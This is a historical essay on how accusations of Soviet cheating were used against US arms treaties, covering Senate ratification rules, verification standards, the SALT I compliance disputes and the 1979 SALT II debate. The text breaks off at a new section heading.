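# How charges of rival cheating have been used against arms treaties, from SALT to proposed AI agreements

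## How the United States approves, checks and leaves arms treaties

Arms control agreements are commitments between states to limit, cut or give up particular weapons, or to stop testing them. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated many of the best-known ones during the Cold War. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced three: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive arms, both signed in 1972, and the SALT II Treaty of 1979. Since the 1970s opponents of such agreements, most of them American, have argued that the other side is cheating or will cheat, and that the United States will not be able to detect the cheating. They made this argument first about the Soviet Union, later about Russia and China, and most recently about a possible agreement with China on artificial intelligence (AI).

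Charges that a rival is cheating work against arms treaties partly because a minority of the Senate can block a treaty and a president can withdraw the country from one. The other reason is that the evidence seldom shows conclusively whether a rival has cheated.

### Getting in and getting out

The Constitution lets the president make treaties only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. As Arthur Rynearson explained in an oral history for the Senate, senators only give or withhold their "advice and consent"; the president ratifies the treaty, though people often say the Senate does. If all 100 senators vote, consent takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Fewer votes are needed when senators are absent. The Senate approved New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 to 26, and with 97 senators voting, 65 would have been enough.

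The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) sets out the steps before that vote, which also favour opponents. The president sends the treaty to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which may recommend it, recommend against it, send it to the full Senate without a recommendation or take no action. Bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty carries over to the next one, and even a motion to set it aside permanently needs a two-thirds vote. A treaty that is short of votes can therefore wait for years without anyone formally rejecting it.

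When a treaty does reach the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", and a simple majority can attach reservations, declarations and other conditions to it. Rynearson's reasoning is that a body free to refuse consent for any reason is also free to set terms for giving it. Conditions offer a cheaper way to slow a treaty than voting it down. In December 1987 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, was already arguing against one: some senators wanted to delay the destruction of missiles under the new Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty until the two sides had dealt with the imbalance in conventional forces. (The text of his speech survives in a declassified file, the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).)

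The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress how far an arms agreement can be verified. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) adds that the intelligence agencies will probably supply their own assessment. An administration therefore has to put its doubts in writing before the Senate votes. Opponents can cite those doubts to win the 34 senators needed to block a treaty, some of whom may dislike it for other reasons and want only a respectable ground for voting no.

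Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, they do not submit to the Senate for advice and consent (National Archives, *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*). Some executive agreements still go to both houses for approval by simple majority, as the SALT Interim Agreement on offensive missiles did in 1972. Negotiators of an AI agreement will have to choose among these forms.

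In practice, the United States can leave an arms treaty without a vote in Congress. The INF Treaty allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, the president could make that finding and give notice without consulting Congress, as President Trump did in 2019, citing a Russian violation.

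The law on leaving treaties is less settled than the practice. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a lawsuit by Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress over President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, without deciding who was right. Presidents have continued to treat the power to withdraw as theirs. It remains unsettled whether Congress could forbid a particular withdrawal by statute, or whether the Senate could consent to a treaty on the condition that it gets a vote on leaving. As things stand, opponents who accuse a rival of cheating must persuade 34 senators to keep the United States out of a treaty, but only the president to withdraw from one.

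### How one side checks the other

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, negotiators first write a text that fixes what each side may and may not do. Monitoring systems then collect data on the other side's forces, and analysts sort the data, compare sources and try to resolve contradictions. Finally, political leaders decide whether the resulting picture amounts to compliance and, if not, what to do about it. The service calls the decision on compliance "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", and no outside court can overrule it. Edward Ifft, a veteran of US arms negotiations, makes the same distinction in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) between monitoring, which gathers information,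 and verification, which is a judgement that political leaders make about it.

Both sides rely for most of their data on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it uses without entering the other's territory. In the SALT agreements the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's means or hide forces from them, but they never defined the term. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Technology and politics*, American negotiators usually explained the omission by saying that Moscow would not openly accept US listening posts in third countries and Washington would not accept a definition that left them out.

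In an on-site inspection, inspectors from the other side or from an international body visit the places an agreement covers. The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first to provide for such inspections extensively on US and Soviet soil. They had become routine by New START. In that treaty's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

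### Adequate and effective

The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that specialists avoid the word "verifiability" because nobody can verify a treaty completely. They speak instead of whether verification is adequate, with a level of confidence that ranges from high to very low.

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered verification "adequate" if US intelligence could detect any Soviet cheating that would "pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance", and do so "in time for the United States to respond effectively". Allan Krass quotes this working definition in SIPRI's *The politics of verification*. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, defended SALT II in 1979 by arguing that the Soviets faced a "double bind", because cheating small enough to escape notice would not be worth the political risk and cheating large enough to matter would be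 detected in time.

In the summer of 1979, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman calculated how likely the United States would be to miss a secret new weapon, in the Mershon Center's *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio. A new weapon has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could watch every stage but research. If it had only an even chance of noticing each of the other four, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. This assumes that the chance of detection at each stage is independent of the others. A suspicious senator could object that one good hiding place might cover several stages at once, which would make the chance of missing the weapon higher.

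Officials in the Reagan administration thought the 1970s standard was too lax. They believed that Moscow broke treaty terms even where it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States suffered politically if it ignored these violations. Their new standard, "effective" verification, was supposed to catch these lesser violations too. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, also wanted provisions that would "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". *The Verification Issue*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation in 1987, described the change as a real tightening that emphasized on-site inspection.

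By the time there was a treaty to defend, the two standards were hard to tell apart. Nitze told reporters in 1987 that the INF Treaty would let the United States detect "any militarily significant noncompliance in time for us to respond appropriately". He conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile, but argued that they could not test it, train crews on it or maintain a base for it without being detected, so it would not amount to a usable force. This was Brown's argument with the major addition of inspectors, but the treaty's defenders were still asking senators to accept some undetected cheating.

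### What people mean by cheating

A violation breaks a binding treaty term. People also use "cheating" to describe ambiguous events, where the evidence fits either a breach or something innocent, and conduct that the treaty allows but the other side resents.

A real violation may not be deliberate. Michael Gleason, a policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, lists misread terms, mistakes and a lack of money or technical skill among the causes. US officials accordingly grade their findings from "compliance concern" through "violation" to "material breach". Moving from the first to the last can take years, as it did from 2013 to 2018 with Russia's INF missile.

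The most stubborn disputes come from gaps in a treaty's text. SALT II banned each side from withholding telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, where this would impede verification. But the treaty did not specify which data verification required, so the country running the test decided what it could encrypt. Americans who recorded a coded Soviet transmission could call it a violation, ambiguous or permitted, depending on how they read the clause. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a missile that the INF Treaty had required the Soviet Union to give up. The United States then learned that Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had them too. None of the three was a party to the treaty, and The Foreign Service Journal recounts that the Soviet side had insisted on the provisions about missiles supplied to allies, with American missiles in mind. Whether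 Moscow had broken the treaty depended on its wording, so better satellites could not have settled the question. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* makes the general point, from the sceptics' side, that inspectors who detect something must still be able to tell whether the treaty permits it.

### Alarms and silence

Monitors can miss a violation or accuse a government that has kept its word. When they miss a violation, the cheater keeps its gains and the other side neglects its defences because it wrongly believes a threat has shrunk. Krass observes that a government which insists on catching every minor breach has to watch more things more closely, and will inevitably accuse the innocent more often.

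How much an alarm, or a year without one, should change someone's mind depends on these error rates and on what that person believed beforehand. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real system, that monitoring has a 30% chance each year of catching a cheater and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest party.

A sceptic who thinks it 60% likely that the rival cheats expects 600 cheaters and 400 honest parties in 1,000 such cases. The monitors will raise the alarm over 180 of the cheaters (30% of 600) and 20 of the honest parties (5% of 400), so after an alarm he should put the chance of cheating at 180 out of 200, or 90%. If they report nothing, the case is one of the 420 cheaters they missed or the other 380 honest parties, so he should put the chance at 420 out of 800, or about 53%.

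Someone more trusting might start with a 10% estimate that the rival is cheating, which means expecting 100 cheaters and 900 honest parties. Alarms will go off for 30 of the cheaters and 45 of the honest parties. After an alarm, this person should put the chance of cheating at 30 out of 75, or 40%, and still think the rival is probably innocent. If no alarm goes off, the chance falls to 70 out of 925, or about 8%.

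After the same alarm, one observer is nearly certain of cheating and the other is only worried, though neither has reasoned badly. The absence of an alarm barely changes the sceptic's view, because a system that misses 70% of cheaters will usually stay silent whether or not anyone is cheating. If each year counted as an independent test, he would need nine years in a row without an alarm before his estimate of the chance of cheating fell below 10%.

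A sceptic who believes that the rival hides its cheating well might put the detection rate at 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, in which case finding no evidence of cheating should not change his mind. Krass quotes a maxim of the reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." As Krass says, this is a tautology, so no evidence can count against it. Some people even treated a lack of evidence as a bad sign. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, according to one account Krass cites, John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor took the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile deployment to mean that one was imminent.

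Better monitoring would help reassure a sceptic who accepts the stated detection and false-alarm rates. If the detection rate rose from 30% to 90% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, a year without an alarm would lower his estimate of the chance of cheating from 60% to about 14%. Better monitoring can do little to reassure a sceptic who thinks the system is inherently unable to detect cheating.

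### Judging a charge

A cheating charge can help defeat a treaty even if it is false, and a true charge may not change any votes, so a charge's accuracy has to be judged separately from its effect. Judging accuracy means asking whether the evidence available at the time supported the charge, and whether archives, inspections or the rival's own admission later confirmed it. The answers can differ, since careful analysts are sometimes wrong and a reckless charge can turn out to be true by luck.

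The next question is whether the charge changed undecided votes or the president's decision. Senators who already opposed a treaty will repeat any good argument against it, so their speeches are weak evidence of what would have happened without the charge. Records of what senators or presidents were thinking while still undecided are better evidence, where they exist.

Better verification would not always have satisfied the people who accused a rival of cheating. According to Gleason, the Reagan administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons mainly because they might have constrained its plans for missile defence in space, but publicly blamed difficulties with verification. Gerard Smith, who led the US side in the first SALT talks, wrote that Nixon had told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, a condition they were unlikely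 to accept. Krass, who collected Smith's remark and others like it, still thought that the worries about most proposals were partly genuine.

According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s believed that the United States would do nothing even if it caught the Soviets cheating, because it lacked the weapons or the will. To answer them, a president would have had to show that he was ready to respond, which satellites and inspectors could not do.

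## The first charges of Soviet cheating, under SALT I, 1972 to 1978

The two SALT I accords of May 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each side two defended areas, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The Interim Agreement was to last five years. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), by John Behuncik, a congressional fellow, it let the Soviet Union keep about 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the United States 1,054. The Soviets could also have up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, but had to scrap an older launcher for each one above 740.

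Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst who worked on the talks, explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the agreement focused on launchers because American monitors could track a silo more easily than a missile. This left each side fairly free to put a better or bigger missile into an existing silo, which led to the most damaging of the early disputes.

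### The commission in Geneva

The ABM Treaty also provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could discuss compliance in private. Each government appointed a commissioner and a small staff, and the two sides met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. They could ask for explanations, volunteer information and agree on technical procedures, such as how to dismantle a silo, but they had no power to rule on disputes.

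American intelligence analysts passed suspicious observations to an interagency working group, and the president decided whether to raise them. Pentagon officials described this process in a paper they drafted for Congress in January 1976. In *SALT Compliance*, President Ford's aide James Connor (1976) recorded Ford's comment that the paper "may answer responsible critics".

The commission could not publish its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal, the US commissioner from 1973 to 1976, thought privacy let each side ask about something odd without outsiders immediately concluding that the agreements were collapsing. His successor, Robert Buchheim, told senators that the Soviets would tolerate the word "cheating" in private talks but not in public.

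This discretion caused problems at home. Six congressional committees received the commission's understandings, but not the minutes of the meetings where American officials decided which suspicions to raise. Senator Edmund Muskie complained to the two commissioners that the public is "more inclined to believe a specific charge that is not specifically answered" than a general assurance. The Pentagon's drafters had already conceded that the tight hold on information may have fed "rumors, faulty allegations, and distortions".

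Washington could still publish under the rule. According to Graybeal, the Americans made clear while negotiating it that no commissioner could veto his own government's decision to publish. They seldom did. The minutes of one June 1974 meeting, filed as *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), stayed secret until the CIA released them in 2003.

### Silos, covers and radars

Article I of the Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. In early 1973 American intelligence saw the Soviets digging new silos in their missile fields, and analysts later estimated there might eventually be about 150. The silos were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown away and the kind of suspension used in launchers. Nixon raised them with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in June 1973, and the Soviets replied that they were building launch-control posts.

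By the end of 1974 American analysts had come to agree. Washington still raised the matter with the commission in early 1975, because it found nothing in the design to stop the Soviets from converting the silos later. It closed the question in 1977. Even Behuncik, a critic of the agreements, thought it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles where the United States was bound to see them. His remaining complaint was that nobody had said whether the Soviets had dismantled the old control posts.

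The charge of concealment rested on a clause in both accords that banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The next sentence exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". In 1974 American monitors saw a marked increase in Soviet covering, including at missile test ranges and over the hulls of submarines under construction. The Soviets answered that none of this broke the accords, that they had always built submarines this way and that American shipyards used covers too. They in turn complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos. Washington said the shelters protected concrete while it cured. Graybeal considered the shelter complaint the only legitimate charge the Soviets raised.

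In April 1975 the United States concluded that the pattern of concealment was no longer expanding and dropped the subject. Behuncik pointed out that some of the concealment might therefore be continuing. When the Soviets spread a large net over a test silo in early 1977, Washington objected again. Moscow denied that the agreement applied, then removed the net.

The radar charge was more serious. Article VI of the ABM Treaty forbade both sides to give air-defence equipment the ability to counter long-range missiles, or to test it "in an ABM mode", so that neither could turn its permitted air defences into a forbidden national missile defence. In 1973 and 1974, American listening posts picked up a signal like that of the SA-5, a widely deployed Soviet air-defence system, during ballistic missile tests. By early 1975 analysts were reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar was tracking the missiles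 in flight.

The Americans raised this in the commission in February 1975. The Soviets replied that they were using the radar as a range instrument, to measure their own test flights, and that the treaty did not limit such use. The United States had declared in 1972 that it did not consider such use prohibited. "That one may have hurt us," Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. American monitors detected no more of this activity after late February, and Washington dropped the matter.

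The Pentagon's drafters called this the "one debatable exception" to a record without clear violations. They thought it pointed to a circumvention of the treaty, if not a breach, because the Soviets had other radars that could have done the job without arousing suspicion, and because they stopped when the Americans asked. Behuncik added that the Soviets had already run more than a dozen tests by then, enough to collect the data they wanted. But an innocent government might also have stopped to end an awkward argument, and nobody had seen the Soviets fire an SA-5 missile at a ballistic target.

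In 1975 American monitors identified a new missile-defence radar on the Kamchatka peninsula. The treaty allowed such radars at existing test ranges, but the list of ranges that the Americans had given the Soviets in 1972 omitted Kamchatka, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected it. The United States eventually accepted Kamchatka as a test range because an older radar of the same type had already stood there when the two sides signed the treaty.

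In the autumn of 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected intense flashes over the Soviet Union, and the press reported that Soviet lasers might be blinding it. Intelligence analysts concluded that the flashes came from gas pipeline fires, but the cause remained in dispute. Behuncik cited an *Aviation Week* report that the energy was at least ten times too great for a fire.

### The SS-19 and the unilateral statement

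The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 313 "heavy" ICBMs, and Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. American planners wanted this limit because a bigger missile can carry more or larger warheads, and enough of them could threaten US missiles in their silos. But the agreement never defined "heavy". The American delegation had proposed a limit on volume, but the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed only that neither would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15%.

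That limit allowed a silo's volume to grow by more than 15%. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows in proportion to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Adding 15% to the depth adds 15% to the volume, adding it to the diameter adds about 32% (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32), and adding it to both adds about 52%. Paul Nitze, who was on the negotiating team, told senators that the Soviets could enlarge only one dimension. The two governments settled the point years later in SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which capped the growth in volume at 32%.

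The US delegation failed to get an agreed definition of a heavy ICBM, so on 26 May 1972 it stated that it would regard as heavy any ICBM with "a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then in service. That was the Soviet SS-11, at about 69 cubic metres. The Soviets made clear at the time that they disagreed. In April 1973 they began testing the SS-19, with a volume of about 100 cubic metres, and by early 1975 they were installing it in place of the SS-11. American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had enlarged the silos beyond the agreed limit.

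The Soviets had therefore ignored the American statement, but they had not broken the agreement. When the Americans raised the missile in the commission, the Soviets replied that the agreement limited launchers and that the two sides had settled the matter in 1972. The Pentagon's drafters accepted that the Soviets had not violated Article II, but accused them of "utter disregard" for the American statement and, again, of circumvention. They warned that the same reasoning, if left unchallenged, would let the Soviets deploy light missiles almost as large as their heavy ones.

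Members of Congress had reason to feel misled. In June 1972 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, assured them that the agreement prohibited converting light missiles into heavy ones and that verifiable limits on silo size reinforced the ban. Jeffrey G. maintained in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) that American negotiators had themselves believed that the Soviets accepted their general definition. But Graybeal testified that the silo limit was meant to keep the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, out of SS-11 silos, and that "no one should have dreamed" that it dealt with the SS-19. The Soviet refusal in 1972 supports his account of what the negotiators knew. He also conceded that some explanations given to Congress had suggested that the unilateral statement was controlling the problem. Senators asked him whether the SS-19 violated the agreement "as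 presented to Congress", even if it did not violate the text.

In April 1975 the commission handed the dispute to the SALT II negotiators, who resolved it by making the SS-19, the missile that had prompted the charge, the upper limit for light missiles.

### A deadline the Soviets missed

The Soviets did admit to one breach. In July 1974 the two governments signed procedures worked out in the commission, which gave each side four months to dismantle an old launcher after its replacement went to sea. In early 1976, before the Americans could raise the matter, the Soviets acknowledged that they were late in dismantling 41 launchers. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more new missile submarines on sea trials until they had.

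Graybeal called this the only Soviet violation he knew of. He testified that the Soviets met the deadline from then on, but the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* is less clear-cut. Of the 67 launchers due to be dismantled by early October 1976, the agency could count at least 39 as fully dismantled. At sites with another 20, the work was essentially complete but some equipment remained.

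The limit on working launchers was what mattered militarily. Raymond McCrory, the head of the CIA's SALT support staff, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was no evidence the Soviets had ever exceeded it. Critics could fairly accuse Moscow of breaking a signed commitment, but not of gaining missiles by doing so.

### The charges go public

Reports of Soviet violations began circulating widely in Congress and the press in late 1974. The Soviet commissioner complained in January and February 1975 that the leaks broke the privacy rule. The Americans first took their own complaints to the commission at a special session from 28 January to 13 February, where they raised the silos, the concealment, the SS-19 and the SA-5 radar. They had known of the silos and the SS-19 since 1973, but analysts needed time to measure the new missile, and officials then argued over how to approach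 the Soviets. To outsiders, it could easily look as though the leaks had forced the government to act.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, was already the leading congressional opponent of détente, the policy of relaxing tensions with Moscow, when his arms control subcommittee held a hearing on Soviet compliance in March 1975. *Securing Peace* (Atkinson 2012) traces his opposition to his beliefs that the agreements left out too many weapons, that the Soviets were using them to pull ahead, and that Nixon and Kissinger had neglected human rights. The charges of Soviet cheating gave him another argument against détente.

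In December 1975 Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had retired as head of the Navy in 1974, told a House committee that Kissinger had kept evidence of Soviet violations from the president. By January 1976 Ford had read the Pentagon's account of each dispute.

Melvin Laird's accusation reached the largest audience. As Nixon's Secretary of Defense, he had recommended SALT I to the Senate in 1972, saying that it had curbed the Soviet missile build-up. In December 1977 he published "Arms Control: The Russians Are Cheating" in *Reader's Digest*, which sold 25 million copies, according to Senator Charles Percy. Percy quoted Laird as calling it incontrovertible that Moscow had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Graybeal responded in a closed hearing almost two years after the article that Laird had "stretched the facts considerably".

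### The State Department's summary and its critics

On 28 February 1978, at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Carter administration sent the Senate a summary of the charges and their outcomes. The State Department also published it as a 14-page pamphlet, *SALT One, Compliance* (1978). For each dispute, the summary reported that the Soviets had stopped the activity, that the evidence had cleared them, or that the agreements did not forbid what they had done. It acknowledged that some cheating under a SALT II treaty might go undetected, but maintained that the United States would catch any large violation in time, which was the usual test of adequate verification.

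Buchheim later summarized this for senators, saying that in every case either the practice had stopped or new information had "allayed our concerns". This was too generous, because the Soviets went on deploying the SS-19 and the United States had changed its definition of a light missile to accommodate it.

Critics also searched the document for contradictions. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper preserved in the CIA's files, pointed to one passage describing trust as important to arms limits and another, five pages later, denying that the United States relied on trust to judge verification. The two passages are compatible, because a government can check a rival without trusting it and still worry that a net over a silo will weaken support for the agreement.

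Behuncik had a better argument. He conceded that several of the charges were not legal violations, but thought the legal details mattered less than the pattern, which was that Moscow exploited every loophole as far as it could. Graybeal, who defended the agreements, described Soviet behaviour in much the same way. He told senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that the Soviets paid attention only to the letter. Both men therefore wanted clear definitions of what a treaty limited, though Graybeal thought that on some points, such as concealment, general wording made it easier to challenge the other side.

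Behuncik also raised the possibility that the Soviets had done as much or worse in places that American monitors could not see. A summary of known cases could not have ruled this out. Opponents of SALT II raised both the charges and this possibility in the Senate debate of 1979.

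## SALT II in the Senate, 1979 to 1980

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. In a May interview reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he had called it a "fair treaty, enforceable treaty, verifiable treaty". Jake Garn, a Utah Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought it neither fair nor verifiable. "It is not possible to verify SALT II at this time," he said that spring in *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, a speech at Hillsdale College.

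Most opponents made both complaints, often in the same speech. Only the complaint about verification had anything to do with cheating.

### What the treaty limited

The treaty was to run through 1985. Daniel Christman summarized its terms for fellow Army officers in *The Selling of SALT* (1979). Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or missiles with MIRVs (multiple warheads that can hit separate targets). No more than 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of those could be land-based ICBMs. Each side could also test and deploy one new type of light ICBM.

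A protocol due to expire at the end of 1981 barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBMs, or sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles with a range over 600 kilometres. The Soviet Backfire, a medium bomber that could reach parts of the United States, did not count toward the treaty's totals. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not build more than 30 a year or extend the plane's range, for example by refuelling it in flight.

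These ceilings would not have changed much. Time magazine reported in April 1979 that the United States had about 2,240 launchers, already just under the final limit, and that the Soviets would have to scrap about 250, probably old ICBMs from the early 1960s.

Negotiators had tried to limit things that satellites could count. Under the treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, once either side had developed and tested a launcher for ICBMs, all launchers of that type counted as ICBM launchers, so analysts did not have to guess what each silo held. Christman thought that the need for verification had also kept missile accuracy out of the treaty, because the United States could not monitor gyroscopes or on-board computers. It could monitor a missile's size, weight, fuel type and number of stages, but to measure weight it relied heavily on data from Soviet test flights.

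### Sixty-seven votes

Alan Cranston of California, the Senate's Democratic whip, estimated that April that 40 senators were strongly for the treaty, ten were leaning towards it, 20 were undecided, ten were probably opposed and 20 were firmly opposed. If everyone who was leaning voted that way, Carter would need 17 of the undecided senators to reach 67 votes, while the opponents would need only four to block the treaty.

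Cranston's figures may have made opinion look firmer than it was. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, put "30 or 35 in the iffy column".

Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, expected two debates to determine the vote, one about hidden Soviet advantages in the treaty and the other about verification, according to a news report from May, *Carter Calls for Senate Ratification*. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, thought the Senate would probably amend the treaty or send it back for more negotiation. John Behuncik had warned in a 1978 paper for the Heritage Foundation that an agreement's chances in Congress would fall severely if it was admitted that the Soviets could evade even part of it. The administration never claimed it could detect every violation, so it had to persuade senators that any violations it might miss would not matter.

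### Listening from Iran

The CIA had monitored Soviet missile tests from two ground stations in Iran, and lost both in the revolution of early 1979. The United States could still count Soviet silos in satellite photographs, but it had lost much of its ability to track a missile in the first part of its flight.

A missile's radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them from a distant listening station until the missile has climbed high enough. For a station at distance *d*, that height is roughly *d*² / 2*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. A missile must climb about 78 kilometres before a station 1,000 kilometres away can receive its signals, and about 314 kilometres for a station 2,000 kilometres away. By then the first stage has burned out and fallen away, and the station has missed the data on it. Doubling the distance quadruples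 the height, which is why the position of the Iranian stations was so valuable.

Administration officials told reporters that they had substitutes for the ground stations, including the U-2 spy plane. Flying at 20 kilometres, a U-2 can pick up signals from about 500 kilometres further away than a ground station can. Garn replied that the plane could not carry a big enough antenna, would have to be in the air when the Soviets happened to launch, and needed permission to fly over other countries. He said that the United States could not replace the stations before 1984, a year before the treaty expired, and called the administration's assurances "a lie".

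He added that secrecy rules prevented him from proving it. The senator and the administration had both seen secret evidence and described it in opposite ways, so the public could not judge between them. Garn also complained that the administration was leaking whatever helped its case, citing the U-2 plan, which had appeared in the *New York Times* the morning after he heard about it in a closed briefing.

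### Coded signals

Each side listened to the telemetry from the other's missile tests, which included measurements of engine performance. An analyst who knows an engine's thrust and the missile's acceleration can calculate the missile's mass, because the same thrust accelerates a lighter missile more. Repeating the calculation through the flight gives an estimate of the missile's launch weight and its throw-weight, the load it can deliver towards a target.

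SALT II used launch weight and throw-weight to separate light ICBMs from heavy ones, and a change of more than 5% in an existing missile's size could make it a "new type". In April 1979 the Soviets still wanted to be able to shrink a missile by up to 12% without it counting as new. The Americans refused, arguing that a smaller missile with more advanced parts could be deadlier than the one it replaced.

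Senator Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican, criticized the State Department's remarks about trust in his 1980 article *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*. He also wrote that the Soviets began encrypting telemetry on a large scale in 1974. Encrypted telemetry is of little use to a listener who cannot break the code, so replacing the Iranian stations would have solved only part of the problem.

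The treaty left each side free to encode its telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification" of its limits. American negotiators had insisted that the Soviets leave the most essential data readable, and this wording established that principle but did not list the data it covered. A list would have been easier to enforce, but it would also have shown Moscow which signals American analysts relied on.

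Humphrey also asked how anyone could verify a 5% change in the volume of Soviet ICBMs when reports put the American uncertainty about the volume of existing missiles at around 10%. The answer depends on the kind of error. If analysts measure the old and new missiles with independent errors of 10%, the error in the comparison is about 14% (the square root of 10² + 10²), nearly three times the permitted change. If their method overstates both volumes by the same fraction, the errors cancel, and analysts can measure the change much more accurately than either volume. Humphrey did not specify which kind of error the 10% was.

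### The case that Moscow would cheat

Garn and Humphrey both began with SALT I, which they believed the Soviets had already violated. Humphrey accused three administrations in a row of denying or hiding the violations, and Garn quoted Lenin as saying that treaties, like pie crusts, are made to be broken. But most of their argument did not depend on how the old disputes over silos, radars and the SS-19 were resolved.

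Opponents of the treaty pointed out that the United States would have to monitor more with weaker intelligence. SALT I had mostly limited numbers of launchers, while SALT II also limited the characteristics of missiles, which are harder to observe. The United States had meanwhile lost its monitoring stations in Iran, and Soviet spies had obtained the secrets of two American satellite systems, the KH-11, which took pictures, and Rhyolite, which intercepted signals. Garn recounted how a former CIA trainee named Kampiles had sold the KH-11 manual to the Soviets for $3,000. If the Soviets knew what a satellite could see and when it would pass over, they could hide things from it more easily.

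Turning even good intelligence into a charge of cheating took a long time. By Humphrey's account, American analysts needed about two years after the first SS-19 test to be confident of the missile's size, although they had the Iranian stations and mostly uncoded telemetry. He also cited three SALT I disputes that took seven years, three years and two and a half years to resolve after the first detection. Even at two and a half years, a dispute that began after the middle of 1983 would have outlasted SALT II.

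Humphrey thought enforcement was the weakest point. He wrote that the Soviets had three times done something the United States had said in 1972 would make it abandon SALT I, and that Washington let it pass each time. He thought the United States would be even less able to compel the Soviets to comply as their forces grew stronger relative to its own.

A senator could have accepted every official assurance about satellites and still found this argument persuasive. It did not depend on the Soviets having broken SALT I. If they had only exploited its loopholes, they could still expect the same slow and mild response if they went further. Under its standard of adequate verification, the administration promised to detect violations in time to respond, which would be of little use if the United States did not respond.

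This argument was less about verification than it seemed. If enforcement depended on the balance of power, as Humphrey wrote, then the remedy was more American weapons, and better listening posts would not have met his objection. He also did not show that the United States would do better without a treaty. It would still have had to monitor Soviet missiles, but without an agreed rule against encryption to appeal to.

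Garn's list of SALT I violations was much less careful. He included the 150 suspicious silos, although American analysts had accepted years earlier that they were launch-control posts. He also said that the Soviets had enlarged other silos beyond the agreed limit, though American intelligence had not found this. He listed the SS-20, a mobile missile with a shorter range than an ICBM, as something that "could be" a violation if it flew slightly further than analysts thought or if the Soviets added a stage. He had a point when he said that photographs and telemetry could not distinguish it from the SS-16, a mobile ICBM. But he told his audience that nobody knew how much the Soviets had hidden successfully, "because we won't find the good ones", which was the same tautology as Amrom Katz's maxim.

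### Objections that had nothing to do with cheating

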